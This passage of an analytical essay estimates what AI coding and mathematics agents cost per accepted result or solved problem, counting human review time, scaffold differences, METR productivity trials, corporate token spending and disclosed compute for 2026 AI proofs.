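The two are equal when 0.75 × (0.50 + r) = 0.60 × (3.00 + r), which gives 0.15r = 1.425 and r = $9.50. That pays for less than five minutes of reading by an engineer who costs $120 an hour.

| Cost of one review | A, per accepted result | B, per accepted result |
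|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.83 | $4.00 |
| $9.50 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| $30 (15 minutes) | $50.83 | $44.00 |
| $120 (one hour) | $200.83 | $164.00 |

At $30 a review, A would cost more per success than B even if its inference were free, because $30 ÷ 0.60 is $50. As reviews get more expensive, the price of inference matters less, and A's cost per success approaches 1.25 times B's, the ratio of B's success rate to A's.

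This changes if the user can run good tests before anyone reads the code. Suppose A and B pass the tests 60% and 75% of the time, the engineer reads only what passes, and half of that is acceptable. Each accepted result then takes two reviews with either system:

A: $0.50 ÷ (0.60 × 0.5) + 2r = $1.67 + 2r

B: $3.00 ÷ (0.75 × 0.5) + 2r = $8.00 + 2r

A is now $6.33 cheaper however long a review takes. B can be cheaper only if its passing patches are better than A's. If the engineer accepts 60% of them, B costs $6.67 + 1.67r, which is less than A's cost once a review costs more than $15. A user with good tests should therefore care most about the quality of the code that passes them, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

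Real projects usually fall between these two cases. SWE-bench has tests for each bug because a person has already fixed it. Someone with a new task has only the project's existing tests, unless they write new ones or trust the agent to write them.

### Amazon's Ergo against Claude Opus 5.5

Amazon published a comparison on 1 December 2026 that can be used to try the formula on current models. Amazon (2026) tested its new open-weight model, Ergo, on software tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training data. Ergo solved 65.4% of them at an average of $1.41 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. Amazon's page gives no cost for Opus 5.5, but The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) quotes a statement from Amazon's cloud division that Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast at a tenth of the cost. The Opus 5.5 figures below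 follow from that statement.

| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 65.4% | 58.6% | 85.3% |
| Cost per task | $1.41 | $1.58 | About $14 |
| Time per task | 14.3 minutes | 21.7 minutes | About 50 minutes |
| Cost per solved task | $2.16 | $2.70 | About $17 |

Opus 5.5 costs nearly eight times as much as Ergo per solved task, but each additional task it solves costs only about $64, or half an hour of an engineer's time. If an engineer reviews every attempt, Opus 5.5 becomes the cheaper model once a review costs more than about $40, or 20 minutes of the engineer's time.

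Waiting can matter even more than review. An engineer who sat idle while the agent worked would cost about $29 per task with Ergo and $100 with Opus 5.5. Including that cost, Opus 5.5 would be cheaper only if each review took more than two hours. Most engineers would do other work while they waited, so waiting probably costs much less than this, though switching between tasks also takes time.

If tests can reliably identify failures, trying Ergo first and sending only its failures to Opus 5.5 would cost about $6.30 a task, less than half the price of using Opus 5.5 alone.

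Other results on Amazon's page show how much the choice of tasks matters. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%, so a buyer looking only at that test would see no reason to pay more for Opus 5.5. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Opus 5.5 completed 60.1% and Ergo completed 20.5%. Amazon also graded code quality against a list of criteria, and both models did much worse than on the tests, with Opus 5.5 scoring 49.6 and Ergo 32.1. These grades suggest that the gap between passing tests and writing good code hasn't closed since METR's study, though they aren't acceptance rates.

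Amazon chose the tasks and sells the cheaper model, so other people's tasks may give different results, and the tenfold difference in cost certainly varies. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) gives Ergo's list prices as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5's prices, $4 and $20, are only four to seven times as high, so it must also have used more tokens on Amazon's tasks to cost ten times as much. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the programmer Adam Bien describes running both models once on an agent that turns podcast transcripts into web pages. Opus 5.5 cost $1.04 and Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, a difference of three to five times. Bien still preferred Opus 5.5 for this job, partly because it followed the required format more closely and asked before including a guest's personal details.

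### One model in seven scaffolds

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks from software, data and office work. Each task has several parts, which a program checks separately. A run gets full credit only if every part passes and the agent has done nothing forbidden, such as tampering with protected files.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two columns apply the formula for accepted results, first without review and then with a $30 review of every attempt. Both count every attempt that earned full credit as accepted, which overstates acceptance if a reviewer would also reject work for poor style.

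| Scaffold | Full credit | Cost per task | Cost per success | With $30 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 32.1% | $0.32 | $1.00 | $94 |
| OpenClaw | 31.0% | $0.32 | $1.03 | $98 |
| Goose | 29.2% | $0.27 | $0.94 | $104 |
| OpenCode | 27.0% | $0.30 | $1.10 | $112 |
| Codex | 24.8% | $0.38 | $1.54 | $122 |
| Nanobot | 24.8% | $0.95 | $3.82 | $125 |
| Claude Code | 23.0% | $0.35 | $1.51 | $132 |

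Without review, a success costs four times as much in Nanobot as in Goose. With review, Claude Code becomes the most expensive choice because it has the lowest success rate, even though a run in Nanobot costs almost three times as much as one in Claude Code. Each pairing had only one run per task, so small differences, such as the three-task gap between Hermes and OpenClaw, mean little.

Nanobot is expensive because it calls the model about 38 times per task, compared with 9 to 15 for the others. Yao and colleagues found one reason for the extra calls in Nanobot's runs with another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. To save space, Nanobot sometimes replaced a tool's output with a short notice before the model had seen it. In one such run, the agent kept rereading small pieces of source code and wrote none of its solution until its 46th request. Nanobot was still expensive even though about 86% of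 its input with this model came from the prompt cache.

No scaffold was best for every model. GLM-5.3 got full credit on 35.8% of the tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex. Goose worked well with GPT-5.6 Sol but poorly with Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged 25.9 points there and 65.1 in OpenCode, counting partial credit. One cause was that Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. A test of two models in one scaffold may therefore partly measure how well each one suits that scaffold.

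In the same data, less than a minute of review per attempt cancels a price difference of about 31 times. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.6 Luna got full credit on 26.3% of the tasks at about 1 cent per attempt, while Sol got full credit on 31.0% at 32 cents. If someone reviews every attempt, Sol is cheaper per accepted result once a review costs $1.70, which pays for 51 seconds of an engineer's time.

Model developers often build scaffolds to suit their own models, and these can use more tokens. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building other agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. Each test case was scored by the worst of three builds, to reward reliability. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the researchers' scaffold and 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex. With instructions to keep testing and improving its work, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7% in the researchers' scaffold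 and 59.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code, which used two to three times as many tokens per build.

Extra tokens don't fully explain the scores, though. Without the instruction to keep improving, Opus 5 used about the same number of tokens in both scaffolds and scored slightly higher in the researchers' own (55.7% versus 51.7%). More reasoning can also make code worse. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 did better on coding tests at high effort than at the more expensive maximum setting, because it wrote simpler solutions that met the requirements more reliably.

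### Whether developers finish sooner

Even a cheap patch that gets accepted is worth paying for only if it saves human time. METR tested whether AI saves developers time in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

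METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

METR considers even these results unreliable, because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

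Omitting such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, five would take 9 hours each and the other five would take 2 hours each, so AI would save 45% of the total time. If the developer submitted only the first five, the trial would measure a saving of 10%.

Agents have also made it harder to measure how long developers spend on a task. Developers often work on something else while an agent runs, so it isn't clear how many hours to count for each task. Some developers did different kinds of work when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. One developer finished none of the tasks where METR had forbidden AI.

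*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for work missing from the trial. It reports time savings of about 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer, compared with about 6% in METR's data overall. Assuming deliberately high values for the missing work gave a saving of about 20%.

These percentages limit what an agent can be worth to an employer. If an hour of work costs $120, an 18% saving is worth $21.60 and a 4% saving $4.80. A company that spent $10 on tokens per hour of work would save money overall in the first case and lose money in the second.

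Workers' estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. They put the multiplier on value at 1.3 for March 2025, around when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The groups and questions differed between the survey and the trial, but the contrast is a good reason to discount the later estimates as well. METR's staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

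Company records don't rely on developers' memories, but it is unclear what to count. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. METR's maintainers rejected many patches for their style, so the assumption about quality is hard to accept without evidence.

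### What companies spend

Spending on coding agents rose faster in 2026 than some companies expected. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) says that Uber used up its annual AI budget by April, after expanding its use of Claude Code. A coding task can take 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. The report doesn't say how large Uber's budget was or what the company got for the money, so the overspending could reflect waste, a very useful tool or a poor forecast.

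Software Engineering Daily's *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* (2026) reports that many employers that had encouraged heavy use are now trying to control it. Amazon told its engineers in October that not every task needs AI (Kobie, 2026, *Our most prolific engineers have demonstrated that neither the developer role nor*). The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* describes large companies capping each employee's usage, switching to smaller models and reserving the most expensive ones for the hardest requests. Caps are easy to apply, but they limit valuable work along with waste. The Ergo figures suggest that sending hard requests to better models makes more sense, provided the company can tell which requests are hard or which answers have failed.

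The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2028 companies will spend more on AI coding tokens than on the average developer's salary. For that to pay off, a developer with an agent would have to produce at least twice as much accepted work as one without. Doubling output is at the top of the range people reported in METR's survey and far above any gain METR has measured in a trial. If companies watch their returns, spending will stay below Gartner's forecast unless agents become much more useful by then.

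MIT Technology Review recommends tracking the cost per merged pull request, which is the total cost of AI-assisted development divided by the number of changes that pass review. This is much better than counting tokens, because failed attempts raise the cost without adding to the number of merged changes. But a team can lower the figure by splitting its work into smaller pull requests or reviewing them less carefully, so the magazine suggests also tracking defects and rework. The total should include engineers' time as well. If a company merges 1,000 pull requests using $10,000 of tokens and 500 hours of review at $120 an hour, each pull request costs $10 in tokens and $60 in review.

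### Measuring accepted work per dollar

A better study would measure accepted work per dollar, including the cost of human time, on tasks not chosen for being easy to grade. A company could take the next few hundred jobs from its backlog and fix that list before deciding which ones agents may do. It would then randomly assign each job to a person working alone, a cheap agent or an expensive one. Engineers would record the minutes they spent writing requests, reviewing and repairing, and the company would add the token bill. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing who or what wrote them. After about six months, the researchers would count how much of the code had needed rewriting.

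Fixing the task list in advance would stop developers from holding back the tasks on which AI helps most, but they might still refuse to do the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, to improve compliance. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would reduce the bias from developers choosing which tasks to submit, but keen AI users would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

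An employer is better placed than METR to run such a trial, since it already assigns its staff's work and pays for both the tokens and the hours. It could start by comparing two agents, such as Ergo and Opus 5.5, which wouldn't require anyone to give up AI. If it gave both the same jobs and recorded review and repair times, it would learn whether checking takes more than 20 minutes, the point at which the more expensive model becomes the better buy.

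## What mathematics agents cost per solved problem

An engineer has to read the code an agent writes, and that can cost more than running the agent. In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking, so an agent can fail many times without taking up much of anyone's time. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem costs $200 and one in fifty succeeds. A solved problem then costs 50 × $200 = $10,000 on average. If a mathematician charging $120 an hour had to spend 20 hours checking each attempt, the cost would rise to $2,600 per attempt and $130,000 per solved problem.

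### How a computer checks mathematics

FrontierMath and similar benchmarks use problems that somebody has already solved, so a program can compare a system's final answer with the right one using very little computation. An open problem has no known answer, so the system has to produce a proof that others can check.

Many AI systems now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checking all of it on university servers. The checks, including one by a second, independently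 written program, finished the next day, and anyone can repeat them with the published scripts. By comparison, mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* (2026).

Lean can verify a proof, but it can't verify that the theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. A person still has to check that by reading the statement, which is usually short even when the proof is enormous.

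Writing a proof in Lean may also cost several times as much as finding it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimates that AI companies spent an average of $110 on computation to solve an open problem, based on nine problems, and $940 to write a solution in Lean, based on 49. The averages cover different problems, and Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain. At those prices, a system that succeeded once in fifty attempts would spend 50 × ($110 + $940) = $52,500 per solved problem if it wrote every attempt in Lean, but 50 × $110 + $940 = $6,440 if it could recognise its bad proofs and write only the good one in Lean. Cheap checking is therefore most useful to a system that can already reject most of its bad proofs.

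### FrontierMath

According to Epoch AI, the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath fell roughly threefold between April and December 2025, as the output tokens needed fell from 43 million with o4-mini to 5 million with GPT-5.2. At $14 per million tokens, GPT-5.2's output cost about $70, so o4-mini's must have cost roughly three times that, or around $200.

The best scores have risen much further on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version. No token count for Astra's run appears to be public, so its cost is unknown. At Astra's list price, a problem would cost $50 if it took a million output tokens and $500 if it took ten million.

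Heavier spending is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. In AISI's FrontierMath experiment, using ten times as many tokens added about 12 percentage points. At that rate, the rise would take nearly eight tenfold increases, far more than anyone could have paid for. The AISI figure comes from older models and only a dozen problems, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for spending to be the main cause.

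### What developers disclosed about their proofs

The most detailed account of an AI proof concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a breakdown can happen. About 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

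OpenAI's staff steered the agents heavily. They began with all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and gave groups of agents different versions of each question. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to settle a question about fluids without viscosity, which is related to the Navier–Stokes problem. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. Later they shared each group's best ideas with the others. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

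The whole effort, which included other problems, used about 300 billion output tokens, of which about 130 billion went to Navier–Stokes. Willison calculated that the 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The agents ran on an unreleased model, so neither figure is what OpenAI spent. Binder estimates a cost of $2.7 million for Navier–Stokes, based on the amount of arithmetic the chips did.

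Developers have disclosed much less about the other well-known proofs of 2026:

| Result | Time | Computation | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 130 billion output tokens | Staff chose the targets, moved agents between them and shared ideas among groups |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | About six weeks | Not disclosed | Alpöge found the general approach, and Claude did more of the work towards the end |
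| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | None known | None known | Researchers helped with the presentation |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture (PSI) | Complete on the third day | None known | None known |

The six weeks for the Riemann hypothesis run from 6 October to 16 November, according to a timeline described in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and led Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that the computing power behind the proof is central to explaining how it was possible, and notes that Alpöge hasn't said how much he used.

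The length of the proof gives a rough minimum cost. If a line of Lean takes about 12 tokens, writing 17 million lines once takes about 200 million tokens, or $4,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million tokens. The search and the discarded drafts could easily have cost a hundred times as much. The total may also include the cost of an earlier failed attempt to prove the hypothesis. Claude found a smaller result during that attempt, which Anthropic published in August 2026, and Alpöge was one of the mathematicians who examined it.

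VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. It says that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof and wrote both the 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the number of steps needed to compute the permanent of an n × n grid grows at least as fast as an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI's proof gives a bound with the smaller power 5/4. Anthropic's result is stronger, but both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, which is enough to settle the conjecture.

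The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that on random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that PSI ran a non-public Anthropic model on its own infrastructure and had a complete proof during the third day. Those three days could have cost anywhere from a few hundred dollars to several million, depending on how many copies of the model ran at once. The system then improved the result twice, so the three days don't include all the work on the final version.

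### The $2,000 for ten problems

A much lower figure began to circulate in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The solutions included new limits on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the solutions to an internal version of Astra and states that the tokens needed to find them "would cost roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". Willison (2026) took this as the price of each solution, but OpenAI's wording refers to the total for all ten. That is about $200 each, the same order of magnitude as Binder's average.

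The $2,000 covers only finding the solutions. People then used the model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model wrote the Lean versions afterwards. If the Lean versions cost Binder's average of $940 each, they added about $9,400. The $2,000 is also notional, because the model was not on sale and OpenAI priced its tokens at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that already was.

OpenAI called the ten results a selection but didn't say how many problems it had tried, an omission Willison noticed immediately. If one attempt in fifty succeeded and every attempt cost $200, finding the ten solutions cost $100,000. If failed attempts ran to a limit of $500 while successful ones stopped at $200, the total would be 10 × (49 × $500 + $200) = $247,000. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the success rate was close to one in fifty, so the $2,000 is best read as the cost of generating those ten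 answers, excluding failed attempts.

### Failures that drop out of the average

Research papers can also leave failures out of their cost figures, even when the authors are open about their method. *h1* (2026) compares a theorem-proving system with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on six problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Both projects report cost conditional on success, which is the average cost of the attempts that produced a proof. On one problem, every *h1* attempt ran out of time in Lean. That problem lowers the success rate but has no conditional cost, so the average excludes it.

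Suppose an attempt costs $100, half of the attempts succeed on each of five problems, and all ten attempts fail on a sixth. The cost conditional on success is $100. However, a user who stopped after the first proof of each problem would spend about $200 on each of the five and $1,000 on the sixth, for a total of $2,000, or $400 per solved problem. *h1* publishes its success rates, so readers can make this kind of correction for its results, but they can't for OpenAI's ten results.

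*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical statements written in Lean, puts the cost of running AlphaProof Nexus at up to $100 per problem, whether or not it finds a proof. Dividing $100 by the success rate gives an upper estimate of the cost per solved problem.

### Who chose the problems

The cost per solved problem depends on which problems are attempted, even when every failure is counted. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems, of which 100 suit AI. An attempt costs $200 and succeeds 20% of the time on those 100 and 0.1% of the time on the rest. The average cost per solution is $1,000 if only the suitable problems are tried and $200,000 if only the others are. Trying all 1,000 problems once costs $200,000 in total and solves about 21 of them, for an average of about $9,600 per solution.

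Developers can usually choose problems that suit their systems, and they make some of these choices before considering cost. AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open Erdős problems, but Daily AI Bites' *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves Decades-Old Math Problems* points out that the researchers had chosen problems that Lean could express. OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes as its main target only after seeing where the early work was heading. In October 2026 it released 706 results at once, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. This total shows how much the system can do, but an average cost would mean little without the list of problems those results came from.

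Binder's list, which the companies didn't choose, ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. Of the top 300, 95 have been resolved since May 2026, including five of the top ten, so the companies can't have solved only obscure problems. The list doesn't show how much they spent on the 205 that remain unresolved.

Expert guidance can similarly reduce cost, because a mathematician who knows which approach to try can prevent many failed attempts. If guidance raised the success rate from one in fifty to one in five, a solved problem would cost $1,000 in tokens instead of $10,000. The $9,000 saved would pay for 75 hours of the expert's time at $120 an hour. Counting the cost of Claude's tokens on the Riemann hypothesis but not Alpöge's weeks of work would therefore make the proof look cheaper than it was.

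### Results needed once and results needed by the thousand

A theorem has to be proved only once, and every mathematician can then use it for free, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can be worth millions of dollars even if the same money would have bought thousands of easier proofs. The cost ratio may not matter much to the buyer either. Binder uses the time needed for one research paper, about 0.37 years of full-time work, as a rough and probably optimistic estimate of how long a successful human solution would take. For a mathematician who costs $100,000 a year, that is $37,000. An agent that cost $10,000 per solved problem, including failed attempts, would still be much cheaper. The human figure also excludes failed attempts, which for the Riemann hypothesis include the work of many people since 1859.

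Cost matters to anyone deciding whether to start. The Navier–Stokes effort would have lost money if the goal were the $1 million prize, since even Binder's estimate is well above that. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computation and doesn't intend to claim the prize. The company presented the result as evidence of how fast its models were improving, so it was presumably paying partly for publicity.

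Waiting would probably have been cheaper. Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given score on mathematics benchmarks falls at least 16-fold a year, and at that rate a $15 million effort would cost less than $1 million a year later. Benchmark prices may be a poor guide to the cost of solving open problems. Still, on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Mathematicians would therefore have had an answer within about ten weeks anyway, so most of what OpenAI gained from its spending was getting a result first.

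A buyer may want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute won't award the prize for a machine-checked proof alone, because mathematicians must also understand it. Reaching that understanding is still expensive. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, and as of 22 November it still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. If the aim is to learn why the hypothesis is true, the cost should include the human hours spent explaining the proof.

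Routine work is different because the same kind of task recurs, such as proving the small steps of a longer argument or showing that a program does what its designer intended. *Eureka* (2026) describes a free public proving service that runs on an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems written in Lean, at a cost of 17 cents per problem in token charges, including all failed attempts. It also proved 850 of 866 statements about computer programs.

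*Beyond the Library* (2026) estimates what earlier systems cost on PutnamBench: about $18 per problem for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, $39 for Hilbert and $169 for Seed-Prover 1.5. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made 1,024 attempts at each problem but solved only 47 problems. Dividing the cost of all its attempts by 47 gives roughly $260 per solved problem, about 1,500 times *Eureka*'s cost. Per problem attempted, it cost only about 100 times as much as *Eureka*. These ratios are imprecise because the estimates for the older systems are based mainly on chip rental, while *Eureka*'s leaves out the computers that ran Lean.

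Easier theorems cost even less. *VERITAS* (2026) first gives a small model one try at each of 244 theorems, then searches for proofs of the ones it missed. A complete run cost $1.44 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $2.25 with GPT-6 Luna, less than a cent per theorem, although each extra proof from the search cost two to three cents. Ten thousand proofs of Putnam difficulty would cost about $1,700 at *Eureka*'s price and $1.7 million at Seed-Prover's.

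### Records that would give a fair estimate

A fair cost per solved problem would be

(tokens for all attempts + Lean checking + human time) ÷ problems solved.

To calculate the cost per solved problem, a developer would have to fix the list of problems before starting and record every attempt, including abandoned ones. The record would include the token counts and model details that any evaluator should publish, as well as the running time of each attempt. It would count the tokens used to write the Lean version separately, because writing it can cost more than finding the solution. People would log the hours they spent choosing problems, suggesting approaches, reading drafts and writing up the result. The developer would also have to state exactly what it had set out to prove, so that a partial result wouldn't count as a full solution.

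*Eureka* comes closest to a full account of cost for routine work, because all its recorded runs are available on request. For open problems, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes account is the best so far, but it omits input tokens, a breakdown by problem and staff time.

A company that wants to keep its costs secret could still publish the percentage of its tokens used on problems it solved. That figure was about 43% for Navier–Stokes. Publishing it for the summer's ten results would show how far the true cost exceeded $2,000.
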